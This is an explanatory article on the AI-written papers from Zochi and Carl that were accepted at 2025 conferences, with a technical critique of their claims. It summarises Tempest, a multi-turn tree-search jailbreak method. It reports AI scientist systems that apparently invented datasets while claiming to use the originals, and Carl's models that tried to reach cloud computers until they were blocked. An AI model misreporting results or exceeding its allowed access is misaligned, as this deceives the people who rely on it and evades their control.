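# Zochi and Carl: AI-written machine learning papers accepted at conferences and workshops in 2025

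## The two companies, their systems and the papers accepted in 2025

Zochi and Carl are AI scientist systems, which are software built on large language models to take a research project from an idea to a written paper. Intology, a startup in San Francisco, built Zochi. The Autoscience Institute, a startup in San Mateo, California, built Carl. In 2025 both companies announced that papers from their systems had passed peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. Workshops at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted papers from both systems. In May 2025 one of Zochi's workshop papers also got into the main proceedings of the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the leading conference on language processing, which is much harder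 to get into than the workshops.

The papers with known titles all deal with language models. One proposes a way to adapt a model to several tasks at once, another proposes a method of bypassing a model's safety training through conversation, and a third examines how early in a model's answer a refusal forms. A Japanese company, Sakana AI, got a machine-written paper through review at another ICLR workshop in the same season, so three companies have some claim to have been first.

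### Intology and Autoscience

Andy Zhou and Ron Arel sign Zochi's papers for Intology, a company whose stated purpose is to automate discovery. Soren Dunn, a founding engineer who joined in January 2025 and worked on Zochi's idea generation, experiments and paper writing, dates the system's debut to 14 March of that year. In its ACL announcement, *Zochi publishes a paper*, Intology promised a public beta that would start with a research copilot, a tool for working alongside people, and gradually add the end-to-end abilities. Its next big announcement, a thread of 19 November (Intology, 2025), introduced a different system, Locus, which runs on its own for several days at a time. Locus beat human experts given the same resources on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and sped up some of the low-level programs that run on graphics chips by up to a hundredfold. In the thread, Intology based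 its case on benchmark scores and mentioned no papers.

Autoscience grew out of a student project by its founder and chief executive, Eliot Cowan, who had worked on machine learning at MIT and at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects. Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically...* that Cowan had several final projects due for machine learning seminars, found the work repetitive, and wrote software to see how much of it a language model could do. The company's goal is now to "condense, say, 10 years of AI research into a single year", eventually with hundreds of thousands of automated researchers building on one another's results. In March 2026 Autoscience announced $14 million in seed funding, led by the investment firm General Catalyst, and a virtual laboratory that invents, tests and deploys specialised machine learning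 models. Trend Hunter's *Autoscience Launches Autoscience Virtual Laboratory* (2026) describes automated scientists that generate and test ideas for algorithms and automated engineers that put the successful ones into use, with the first deployments in finance. Buntz (2026) reports in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab* that Carl has a successor, Mira. The company's pitch to customers is the output of a machine learning research division without the staff. Autoscience, like Intology, has moved on from papers, and the 2025 acceptances now look like an early demonstration for both. Cowan told Buntz at the time that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building".

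### How a machine learning paper gets accepted

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, and a conference paper is a full research article that counts towards a career as a journal article does in other fields. The authors submit it by a deadline with their names removed. The reviewers are also anonymous to the authors, which makes the review double-blind. Several reviewers comment on the paper and score it. The authors can answer in a written rebuttal, and reviewers sometimes change their scores in response. A more senior reviewer reads everything and writes a meta-review, a summary judgement with a recommendation. The conference's chairs make the final decision. Accepted papers enter the main conference and its permanent, archived proceedings.

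ACL splits this procedure in two. Authors first submit a paper to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service that the ACL conferences share and that runs in cycles through the year. ARR handles the reviews, the rebuttal and the meta-review. The authors then commit the paper and its reviews to a particular conference, whose chairs can accept it to the main proceedings or to a companion volume called Findings, or reject it. The meta-review score of 4 out of 5 that Intology cites comes from ARR. The conference chairs made the separate decision to put Zochi's paper in the main proceedings later.

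Workshops are smaller than main conferences. Each is usually a one-day meeting on a narrow theme, attached to a big conference but run by its own organisers, who recruit their own reviewers and set their own standards. Workshops exist partly so that people can show unfinished work, and most accept a much larger share of submissions. Many don't formally archive their papers, so authors can extend the same work and submit it to a main conference afterwards, as happened with Zochi's best-known paper. ICLR created the Tiny Papers track, which accepts papers of only a few pages into its workshops, to give newcomers an easier start.

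"Accepted at ICLR" can refer to a paper in the main conference or to a paper of a few pages in one of its workshops. The workshops share the conference's name and venue but have different reviewers and acceptance standards.

### What the makers say about the pipelines

Intology says Zochi works in stages. It first processes thousands of papers from a field and extracts their methods, limitations and recurring patterns. It then uses these to propose a research direction, ideally one that connects papers nobody had connected before. Next, it writes code for the proposed method, then designs and runs controlled experiments, including ablations, which remove a component to measure its contribution. It runs many trials in parallel. Intology says testing a method usually takes hours and a full paper takes days.

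According to the company, people gave Zochi only a research area for the ACL paper, "novel jailbreaking methods". Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Zochi chose attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, designed a method that searches a tree of possible conversations, coded and tested it, and wrote the text. People made the figures, fixed formatting and wrote the rebuttal.

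A system that both invents a method and measures it could improve its score by changing the measurement. To prevent this, a stage that Intology calls its automatic validation engine generates the evaluation scripts from standard datasets and leaves them unmodified throughout testing. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested two other AI scientist systems and found that both seemed at times to invent a dataset and then report results as if they had used the original, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). Fixed datasets would help prevent that, but software still writes the scoring scripts, so someone has to read them. Intology says its staff checked all results and code before submitting.

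In AI News' *Autoscience Carl the first AI scientist writing peer reviewed papers* (2025), Autoscience describes Carl's work in three steps. Carl reviews existing research and forms a hypothesis, then writes code, runs the experiments and plots the results, and finally assembles the paper. It uses several language models to do this. Staff tell it to "continue" or "stop" at certain points, which Autoscience says saves computing time. They also copied text by hand between Carl and some newer OpenAI models that Carl could not yet call automatically.

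Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience's models very often try to connect to cloud computers or gather their own data, and that the company blocked this completely for the experiments in question. Carl's papers therefore could not rely on data it had collected itself. Cowan also said that the company adds the results of internal studies to the body of work its systems read, and that it sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read.

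These descriptions come from the people selling the systems, and outsiders can check only part of them. Intology has put code and a technical report for Zochi in a public repository. *Zochi (Intology)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI research systems with scores from May 2026, notes that both cover an earlier version and that the current pipeline is not fully open. This matters especially for the ACL paper, which Intology credits to a substantially more advanced version than the one behind the workshop papers. An outside researcher can read the paper and run the benchmark code, but can't enter "novel jailbreaking methods" and see what the system produces. The same catalogue gives Zochi full marks for autonomy, but its stated reason is that autonomy is the design target. The ACL announcement doesn't name the language models inside Zochi or give the number of ideas or runs that failed before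 this one worked.

Less is public about Carl. Neither AI News nor Buntz reports how Carl's models divide the work, what a paper costs to produce or how many projects got a "stop" signal. Without the number of stopped projects, it is hard to know whether the four submissions were most of Carl's output or a small selection.

### The papers

Carl's acceptances came first. On 3 March 2025 AI News reported that ICLR workshops had accepted Carl's papers in the Tiny Papers track, and that Autoscience had withdrawn them to avoid controversy while organisers worked out rules for such work. Buntz's article of late April and Undark both give the usual count of three papers accepted out of four, and neither mentions the withdrawal. The count fairly reflects the reviewers' decisions, but a reader could easily mistake it for the number of papers Carl had in the ICLR programme.

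Zochi's papers followed within days. On 13 March, Zhou (2025) posted *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (CS-ReFT) as a single-author preprint. An index of workshop proceedings lists Zhou and Arel (2025) as joint authors and the ICLR workshop SCOPE as the venue. The jailbreaking paper first appeared as Zhou and Arel's *Siege* (2025). ICLR's site now lists it as Zhou and Arel's *TEMPEST*, at a workshop on building trust in language models.

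Carl's full-length paper, *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations*, developed an idea from the withdrawn papers. ICLR still lists this paper, so Autoscience apparently did not withdraw it.

| Public by | System | Title | Venue and track | Reviewer scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Carl | Three papers, titles not found | ICLR 2025 workshops, Tiny Papers track | Not found | Accepted, then withdrawn by Autoscience |
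| 26 April 2025 | Carl | One paper from the same batch, title not found | ICLR 2025 workshop | Not found | Not accepted |
| 13 March 2025 | Zochi | *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (CS-ReFT) | ICLR 2025, SCOPE workshop | Not found | Accepted, stayed in the programme |
| 14 March 2025 | Zochi | *Siege: Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Large Language Models with Tree Search* | ICLR 2025, Building Trust workshop | Not found | Accepted, stayed in the programme under the title *TEMPEST* |
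| 14 March 2025 | Zochi | A third acceptance by Dunn's count, title not found | ICLR 2025 workshop | Not found | Unclear |
| 26 April 2025 | Carl | *Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* | ICLR 2025 workshop, full-length paper (workshop's name not found) | Not found | Accepted, stayed in the programme |
| 27 May 2025 | Zochi | *Tempest: Automatic Multi-Turn Jailbreaking of Large Language Models with Tree Search* | ACL 2025, main conference, through ARR | Meta-review 4 | Accepted and published |

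The third Zochi acceptance may not be a third paper. Dunn writes that ICLR workshops accepted three, but only two titles turn up. Intology writes that an early version of Tempest "had been accepted to the ICLR workshops", in the plural, and authors can often show the same work at more than one workshop. One guess that fits both statements is that two workshops accepted Siege, the early version, and one accepted CS-ReFT.

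Dunn also reports that Zochi's papers averaged 7.67 out of 10 "on NeurIPS guidelines", the reviewing guidelines of another large machine learning conference. That number doesn't belong in the scores column because Dunn doesn't identify who or what did the scoring, and reviewers at an ICLR workshop would have had no particular reason to use another conference's scale.

Siege and Tempest are two versions of the same work, so counting them separately overstates how many ideas Zochi got through review. Intology says Zochi significantly improved the design and ran more comprehensive experiments between the two. The headline results did not change. The record of Siege and the ACL announcement both report success in 100% of test cases on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and 97% on its GPT-4.

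ICLR's public listings confirm that CS-ReFT, the jailbreaking paper and Carl's full-length paper were accepted. Carl's three short papers were withdrawn before the conference, and the evidence for their acceptance seems to be Autoscience's own account, which the press repeated, though there is no special reason to doubt it.

### The claims to be first

In March 2025, Autoscience claimed that Carl was the first AI system to write papers that passed double-blind peer review, and AI News repeated the claim. Cowan was more careful, telling Buntz that it was the first time "to my knowledge" that legitimate, end-to-end AI-generated research had done so. The claim holds only if a favourable decision from workshop reviewers counts as passing peer review, even for a paper of a few pages that its makers then withdrew. It also requires allowing some human help, since Autoscience's staff worked on the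 related-work section and the language of Carl's debut paper.

Sakana AI's supporters base its claim to be first on the absence of human help. Read literally, the title of the company's own announcement, *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, claims only a first for Sakana's system. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), from a Canadian research institute whose faculty member Jeff Clune worked on the project, goes further and calls the result the first case of a fully AI-authored paper clearing formal academic scrutiny. The word "fully" matters because Autoscience says, as Scientific American notes, that ICLR workshops accepted Carl's papers before Sakana's. If only the order of acceptance counted, Autoscience would have the stronger claim.

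Autoscience also points out that reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers but only one of Sakana's three, that Carl's papers went through meta-review, and that they went to standard workshops rather than a niche one for negative results. These points don't show who was first, and they are weak evidence of quality because one different decision on either side would change the acceptance rates a great deal. The full-length paper in April supports Autoscience's case better, since the company says that people changed only its citations and formatting, but Sakana's paper was already out by then.

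In its ACL announcement, Intology acknowledges that several groups, itself included, had already got AI-generated work into workshops. It claims only that Zochi is the first AI system "to independently pass peer review at an A* scientific conference". A* is the top grade in CORE, a ranking of computer science conferences. ICLR also has that grade, so the claim holds only if a workshop at ICLR doesn't count as ICLR. Intology addresses this in a footnote, noting that CORE generally gives workshops a C. The distinction is reasonable, and most researchers would make it without a ranking. But while Zochi may have produced the research by itself, it did not pass review independently, because Intology's staff wrote the rebuttal and dealt with the reviewers.

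Without that word, Intology's claim is the most defensible of the three, since neither Autoscience nor Sakana reports a main-conference paper from 2025. But each company can only be first among those who announced an accepted AI-written paper. Double-blind reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, and Scientific American reports that journals and conferences usually lack the tools to detect AI-generated contributions reliably. Someone with no product to promote could have had an AI-written paper accepted earlier without announcing it.

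## What the papers claim and how well their evidence supports it

Tempest, the paper accepted at ACL, is about automatically testing chatbots' safeguards over several turns of conversation. Intology reports very high success rates against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both models were about two years old when ACL accepted the paper, so the results are a poor guide to how the method would perform against newer models.

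Zochi's other paper, CS-ReFT, is easier to check in detail because it is short, has a single table of results, and extends a published method so closely that readers can compare the two papers directly. Carl's full-length paper is about how early in a reply a model's refusal forms, and readers can compare it with a good deal of other work.

### Fine-tuning, LoRA and ReFT

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a hidden state for every token. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that holds information about the token and its context. The list has 4,096 numbers in Llama-2-7B, the open model from Meta that Zochi adapted. That model's weights, which number about 6.7 billion, determine how each layer turns one set of hidden states into the next.

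Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples of some behaviour, such as following instructions. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a lot of memory and produces a full copy of the model for each purpose. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the standard method for reducing memory and storage. It freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the weight matrices. LoRA builds each correction by multiplying a tall, narrow matrix by a short, wide one. A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has almost 17 million entries, but if the narrow side (the rank) is 16, the two smaller matrices have only about 131,000 in total. After training, developers can add the correction to the original weights, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

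In *ReFT*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed representation fine-tuning, which edits a model's hidden states while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The idea came from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models. Researchers in that field run a model on two inputs and copy part of the hidden state from one run into the other. If the answer changes as predicted, that part carried the information they were testing for. ReFT also replaces part of the hidden state, but it learns the replacement values from training examples.

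The main version, LoReFT, changes a hidden state h as follows:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

R is a matrix with r rows, each a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space of hidden states. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. Rh gives the hidden state's position along those r directions, and Wh + b gives a better position, learned in training. The bracket is the difference between the two positions, and multiplying it by the transpose of R converts it into an adjustment to all 4,096 numbers. In three dimensions with r = 2, the edit would be like moving a point in a room anywhere horizontally without changing its height. Training adjusts only R, W and b, which at rank 4 contain about 33,000 numbers per edit.

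Wu and colleagues tested LoReFT on more than 20 datasets. It used 15 to 65 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA and beat it on common-sense questions and instruction following. It did worse on arithmetic, averaging 42.6% across four sets of maths problems with the older LLaMA-7B model, compared with 46.9% for LoRA.

### What Zochi added

Training a model to improve one skill can damage another, a problem known as cross-task interference. A single ReFT edit has to serve every skill at once, so one would expect it to suffer from this. Zochi's proposal was to learn several edits, ideally one per skill, along with a small network called a router that decides which of them to apply to a given input:

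$$h' = h + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, R_i^{\top}(W_i h + b_i - R_i h)$$

Each edit has its own R, W and b, and the router supplies the α values, which lie between 0 and 1. A request that involves both arithmetic and judging the tone of a text could switch on two edits. The router and the edits are trained jointly, which is supposed to determine which edit handles which skill without anyone having to decide in advance.

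The experiment used four edits. The router passed the first token's hidden state through a layer half as wide and produced four numbers, one per edit. An edit was fully on if its number was above 0.5 and off otherwise.

The idea is sensible and a modest step from earlier work. Wu and colleagues had written in their limitations section that they were exploring whether separately learned subspaces could work together, and that early results were encouraging. Zhou cites several earlier systems that route inputs among LoRA-style modules. Many workshop papers written by people make a contribution of about this size.

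CS-ReFT departs from ReFT in a way that deserved more attention. Under ReFT's original definition, two edits cannot act on the same token in the same layer. CS-ReFT applies the sum of several edits to one hidden state, so the edits can interfere with each other, and the paper's argument depends on this not happening.

Zhou describes the subspaces as "disjoint", but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it. The orthonormality condition applies only to the rows within one edit's matrix. To keep two edits apart, training would also have to hold every row of one matrix at right angles to every row of the other, but the training objective includes only the task error and an optional penalty for switching on many edits. A few directions picked at random from 4,096 dimensions would barely overlap, which favours the method, but training doesn't pick directions at random, and four edits trained on the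 same data could end up pushing in similar directions. Even edits with completely separate subspaces could still interfere, because each edit computes its target from the whole hidden state and every later layer mixes the directions.

### The win rate and the figures beside it

The paper's evidence is a score on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions like those people give to chatbots. The tested model answers each instruction, and a second language model, the judge, picks the better of that answer and one from a fixed reference model. The win rate is the share of instructions for which the judge picks the tested model's answer.

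CS-ReFT had a win rate of 93.94%, compared with 85.60% for LoReFT and 86.30% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the version of the test that Wu and colleagues used, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. CS-ReFT's answers were never compared directly with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, and its higher win rate doesn't mean that a small model with a few edits has caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in knowledge, coding or mathematics.

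The table below gives the results in the CS-ReFT paper and adds where each win rate came from. RED is an earlier method for editing hidden states, and DiReFT is a version of LoReFT without the orthonormality condition or the subtraction.

| Model | Win rate | Share of weights trained | Origin of the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 86.30% | – | AlpacaEval's developers |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | 81.10% | – | AlpacaEval's developers |
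| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 71.40% | – | AlpacaEval's developers |
| Llama-2-7B, full fine-tuning | 80.93% | 100% | The RED paper |
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 81.48% | 0.1245% | The RED paper |
| Llama-2-7B, RED | 81.69% | 0.0039% | The RED paper |
| Llama-2-7B, DiReFT | 84.85% | 0.0039% | Wu and colleagues, average of two runs |
| Llama-2-7B, LoReFT | 85.60% | 0.0039% | Wu and colleagues, average of two runs |
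| Llama-2-7B, CS-ReFT | 93.94% | 0.0098% (as claimed) | Zochi |

All eight comparison figures in the CS-ReFT table match those in *ReFT* to the second decimal place, and so do the parameter percentages. Zochi evidently copied them, since fine-tuning involves random choices and fresh runs would not have produced identical numbers. Copying baselines is common in this field, and Wu and colleagues took six of the eight from earlier work, but they marked each borrowed figure and named its source. The CS-ReFT table has no such marks, so a reader could easily think that Zochi had run nine systems under the same conditions when it had run one.

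Comparing against borrowed baselines is fair only if the new run matches the old ones in everything except the method, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell. It doesn't specify the training data, the rank of the edits, or the judge. The training data could matter a lot. Wu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a large collection of instructions with highly rated answers, and when they cut it to 1,000 examples, LoReFT's win rate fell from 85.60% to 81.91%. When they halved the rank instead, it fell by only about a point and a half. If Zochi trained on different data, some of its eight-point lead over LoReFT may come from the data rather than from its routers or subspaces.

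The paper also doesn't state which version of AlpacaEval it used. It cites the article that introduced a correction for answer length, which came after the version used in *ReFT*. Scores from the two main versions differ widely. *ORPO technical review* (2026), a commentary on another fine-tuning method, gives results for a tuned Llama-2-7B of 81.26% on AlpacaEval 1.0 and 9.44% on 2.0. A score of 93.94% therefore almost certainly comes from 1.0, like the baselines. That makes the comparison less unfair than it might have been, but the score probably isn't corrected for length. Language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, and the paper doesn't report how long CS-ReFT's answers were.

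The eight-point gap is unlikely to come from chance in the choice of prompts, since it is several times the sampling error on 805 instructions. Selection among runs is harder to rule out. Zochi runs many trials in parallel, and if it tried dozens of configurations and kept the one with the best AlpacaEval score, the reported figure would be too high even with every evaluation script untouched. Wu and colleagues avoided tuning on the test by choosing their settings on a separate dataset and an older model, and they complained that much of the literature on parameter-efficient fine-tuning does tune on the test. Zochi's paper doesn't describe how the system chose its final settings, and it reports one number with no repeated runs and no range.

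### The missing test for interference

According to the abstract, CS-ReFT "prevents cross-task conflicts more effectively", but no experiment in the paper measures a conflict between tasks. Zhou justifies using AlpacaEval by saying that following instructions implicitly involves several subtasks, such as reasoning and common sense. That's true, but AlpacaEval gives only one overall score, so a model that got better at writing tasks and worse at reasoning tasks could still have a higher win rate.

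A direct test of interference would not have been difficult. One could train a single edit on arithmetic alone and another on arithmetic and common-sense questions together, then compare their arithmetic scores. The drop in score measures the interference, and it should be smaller with CS-ReFT if the method works. The ReFT paper had already set up both kinds of task, and LoReFT was weak on arithmetic, so arithmetic was an obvious place to look for an improvement. Zochi instead used only the instruction-following benchmark, on which LoReFT already beat every other fine-tuning method in the comparison.

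The paper also has no ablations, though several would have been informative:

- one edit with the same total rank as the four together, to test whether splitting helps
- four edits that are always on, to test whether the router helps
- LoReFT trained again with Zochi's own data and settings, to separate the method from the set-up

The limited evidence available suggests that orthonormality helps only slightly. DiReFT drops both the orthonormality condition and the subtraction, and it scores only 0.75 points below LoReFT. An advantage of more than eight points from "orthonormal subspace constraints" would therefore be surprising, although the DiReFT and LoReFT runs had no router.

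Intology describes ablations as a normal stage of Zochi's pipeline, so it is odd that the paper reports none. They may not have fit in a short paper, or the system may not have run any for this project. Either way, readers have very little evidence that the method described produced the high score.

### A router with nothing to route on

The description of the router has a more basic problem. As described, the router takes its input from the first token. Llama-2 reads from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The first token's hidden state therefore can't contain any information about the rest of the request.

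The problem is worse in practice because the first token is normally the same every time. Llama-2's standard software puts the same start marker at the beginning of each input. Even without the marker, a typical instruction-tuning set-up wraps every request in a template that opens with the same words. The router would therefore receive the same 4,096 numbers for every request and, because it is a fixed network, would set the four switches the same way each time.

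With the α values fixed, each of CS-ReFT's four low-rank edits is permanently on or off, so their sum is a single low-rank edit with at most four times the original rank. CS-ReFT would then amount to ordinary representation fine-tuning with a larger edit, and the router would only store four constants.

This conclusion is based on the paper's text, and the code may do something different. The method section gives the first token's hidden state only as an example of a suitable input, but the description of the experiment says it was the input used. Using the last token of the instruction, or an average over all the tokens, would solve the problem. If Zochi's code did that, the method could work as intended and the paper describes it incorrectly. If the code did what the paper describes, something else produced the 93.94% and the paper's explanation of that result is wrong.

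### The parameter count

The efficiency claim for CS-ReFT is wrong, because the router alone has more parameters than Zhou reports for the whole method. Zhou reports training 0.0098% as many parameters as the base model has, calls this "a 12.7x reduction compared to LoRA", and describes the router as tiny. According to the paper, the router has an input layer from d to d/2 and an output layer from d/2 to 4. The paper doesn't give a value for d, but it is the size of Llama-2-7B's hidden state, which is 4,096. The input layer has 4,096 × 2,048 = 8,388,608 weights and the output layer has 2,048 × 4 = 8,192, for a total of 8,396,800. Bias terms add about two thousand more parameters.

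| | Trainable parameters | Share of Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| CS-ReFT's router, from the stated dimensions | 8.40 million | 0.125% |
| LoRA baseline | 8.39 million | 0.1245% |
| All of CS-ReFT, as claimed | 0.66 million | 0.0098% |
| LoReFT baseline | 0.26 million | 0.0039% |

The router alone is almost 13 times the size claimed for the whole method. It is about as big as the entire LoRA baseline, so the method doesn't deliver the claimed reduction. If the four edits take up 0.0098%, the full method totals roughly 0.134%, slightly more than LoRA and about 34 times as much as LoReFT.

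By the paper's own definitions, the 0.66 million parameters must include the router, because the paper defines parameter efficiency as the fraction of trainable parameters and states that training updates the router along with the edits. A two-layer router of that size could have at most about 160 units in its middle layer, even with no parameters left for the edits, but the paper gives that layer 2,048 units.

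The 0.0098% may cover the edits but not the router. Four edits of rank 4 at each of five layers would have about 655,000 parameters, or 0.0097%, which is close to the claimed figure. Or the actual router may have been much smaller than the one described in the text. If the CS-ReFT experiment is in the public repository that *Zochi (Intology)* lists, counting the trainable parameters would be quick. The calculation here uses the dimensions in the paper and the known size of Llama-2-7B.

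The error has little practical effect. Eight million parameters take up about 17 megabytes, which is negligible for a seven-billion-parameter model, and the mistake has no bearing on the win rate, since full fine-tuning trains every weight and scores lower than LoRA. But the figure is one of the two headline results and appears in the abstract, and multiplying two numbers from the paper shows that it can't be right. The human experts who, according to the acknowledgements, carefully checked the results and code missed the error, and so did the workshop's reviewers.

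*An "AI researcher" has written a paper on optimizing AI architecture*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, also repeats the figure. It quotes Intology's public announcement that CS-ReFT let Llama-2-7B surpass GPT-3.5 "using only 0.0098% of model parameters". The post's author took this to mean that an AI had made a language model several orders of magnitude more efficient. Even a correct percentage would not show that, because it measures only the share of parameters that training adjusts. The adapted model still needs all 6.7 billion of its original weights to produce each word.

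### Carl's refusal probe

*Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations* has a simpler design. It examines when a chatbot's refusal of a request becomes predictable. Carl trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to predict refusals from the model's hidden state at the first token of its reply. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The classifier was right on 93.1% of the examples that Carl had held back from training. In a further experiment, Carl changed these early hidden states and found that doing so could "decisively flip model decisions".

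Researchers call a classifier of this kind a probe. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the outcome in an easily readable form. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because a hidden state contains a lot that never affects the answer. The second experiment therefore tests whether changing the hidden state changes the decision, which would show that the connection is causal. Combining these two experiments is a standard and sound method.

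The 93.1% score is hard to judge because the abstract omits the model, the dataset and the share of test prompts that the model refused. The probe did very well if the model refused half of them, since guessing would score 50%. But if the model refused 90%, always predicting "refusal" would score 90%, about three points below the probe.

Vocabulary could also account for much of the score. Researchers usually study refusal by mixing harmful requests with ordinary ones, and harmful requests contain telltale words. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* trained probes to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones at different stages in the training of OLMo, an open language model. It measured their success by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes scored about 0.9 even near the very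 start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing, probably because a few distinctive words were enough to separate the prompts. A probe on an untrained copy of the model, or a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, would show how much of Carl's 93.1% could come from vocabulary alone.

A related worry is that the probe detects harmful requests rather than refusals. The two usually occur together in test sets, but the model represents them differently. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the model's internal assessment of harmfulness largely intact. Distinguishing the two requires testing the probe on harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

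The reply's opening word could also explain the result, because refusals tend to begin in a few set ways. If Carl took the hidden state after the model had produced "Sorry", predicting a refusal would be trivial. If Carl took it just before, the probe may still be detecting the word that is about to appear. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of this in a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The refusals it studied came from lack of knowledge, and nearly all began "As of my knowledge cutoff". When the researchers mapped their probe onto the model's vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all variants of "as". They concluded that the signal was a commitment to an opening phrase and not a general form of self-knowledge. They didn't test whether safety refusals work the same way, but the same explanation could apply to Carl's result.

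### How close other work came

More than a year after Carl's paper, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) ran a very similar probe with many of these controls in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*. They studied four open reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and took the hidden state at the first token of that thinking. Their prompts included 2,500 harmful requests and several thousand benign ones. Four safety classifiers labelled each final answer, and an answer counted as a refusal only if at least three agreed.

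The probe predicted the eventual outcome with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95. The range rose to 0.90–0.97 when harmful and benign prompts were pooled, which would be expected if part of the pooled score comes from telling the two kinds of prompt apart. Ri and colleagues also reported balanced accuracy, which was about 88% for the best model. This measure averages the success rates on refusals and on compliant answers, so a lopsided test set can't inflate it. Carl's 93.1% is higher but isn't comparable, because it is plain accuracy on an unnamed model.

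They also ran the first-word control, in which a classifier that knew only the first token the model had produced did little better than chance on most of the models. This result is more reassuring for reasoning models, whose thinking presumably opens in much the same way whatever the request, than for ordinary chatbots, where the first word of the reply often reveals the answer.

Carl was probably right, then, on the main point that a model's refusal is largely readable before it has written anything of substance. Ri and colleagues also traced the signal back through the prompt and found that it was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end, just before the model began to write. They caution that an early decision isn't necessarily a hasty one, since some requests are so plainly harmful or harmless that they need no further thought. This caution applies equally to Carl's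 paper.

Carl's finding has a weaker claim to being new. The abstract describes the formation of refusals as "underexplored", but Arditi and colleagues (2024) had reported most of the finding about a year earlier in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. They found that a model refuses when a single direction is present in its hidden states and complies when it is absent. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a later study that follows their procedure, takes the direction from the last token of the prompt template, immediately before the reply starts. Carl's location is either the same or one token away, depending on how one counts the first token. A logistic regression essentially learns a direction that separates refusals from compliant answers, and the experiment that Carl reports as confirmation intervenes on that direction to reverse the model's decision.

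The two directions may not be identical. Arditi and colleagues' method takes the difference between the average hidden states of two groups of prompts, while logistic regression finds the direction that best separates them. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the two methods gave noticeably different results because the difference in averages also reflected the topic of the questions. Comparing the methods for safety refusals would have been a small contribution, but Carl's abstract doesn't mention such a comparison.

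The flipping experiment needs its own control, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt a model's output, and a garbled reply can be mistaken for a changed decision. The usual control is to push equally hard in random directions and count how often the decision flips. The abstract doesn't report a flip rate for either kind of push.

Arditi and colleagues' work had also produced an even simpler way to predict a refusal. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes it as adding up the probabilities that the model gives to typical refusal words at the start of its reply, which requires no training or access to hidden states. Carl's probe would be worth having if it clearly outperformed this method, but Carl's paper reports the 93.1% without that comparison.

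## How much of the work people did

Intology and Autoscience both present their systems as researchers that need very little help, but both also list things their staff did. These lists describe the work from idea to draft much better than they describe choosing a topic, picking a paper to submit and answering the reviewers.

### What the labels mean

The companies use "AI-written", "end-to-end" and "autonomous" almost interchangeably, but a paper can deserve one label and not another.

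A paper is AI-written if its ideas, experiments and text came mostly from an AI system. One could check this by looking for the hypothesis and results in the system's output, then comparing its last draft with the version reviewers saw. If the companies' accounts are accurate, all the Zochi and Carl papers meet this definition.

A system works end-to-end if it carries out every stage itself, but definitions differ on which stages count. Cowan told Buntz that the work runs from generating a hypothesis to preparing the manuscript. Sakana AI also includes every reference and all the formatting, which would exclude Carl's papers. Intology goes furthest and says Zochi can complete the whole process "from literature analysis to peer-reviewed publication". Tempest, the ACL paper, doesn't meet that definition, because the process includes replying to reviewers and Zochi didn't do that.

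A run is autonomous if people give the system its instructions and then make no decision that depends on what it produces. One could test this by preventing anyone from intervening after the first instruction and seeing whether the same paper reached the conference. Designing the system beforehand doesn't count as interference, though the distinction is less clear when the design is aimed at one occasion. For example, *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) credits Lange with tailoring Sakana's pipeline to the workshop that received its papers.

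Carl did most of the tasks involved in producing its first papers, but staff decided at certain points whether it could continue. Cowan told Buntz that the company was still working towards full autonomy.

Agents4Science, a Stanford-hosted conference for research led by AI systems, has a more practical scheme, set out in its *Paper Submissions*. The scheme grades each paper on four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing the experiments, analysing the data and writing. An A means people did more than 95% of a stage, and a D means AI did more than 95%. The overall score goes up to 12, which implies zero to three points per stage.

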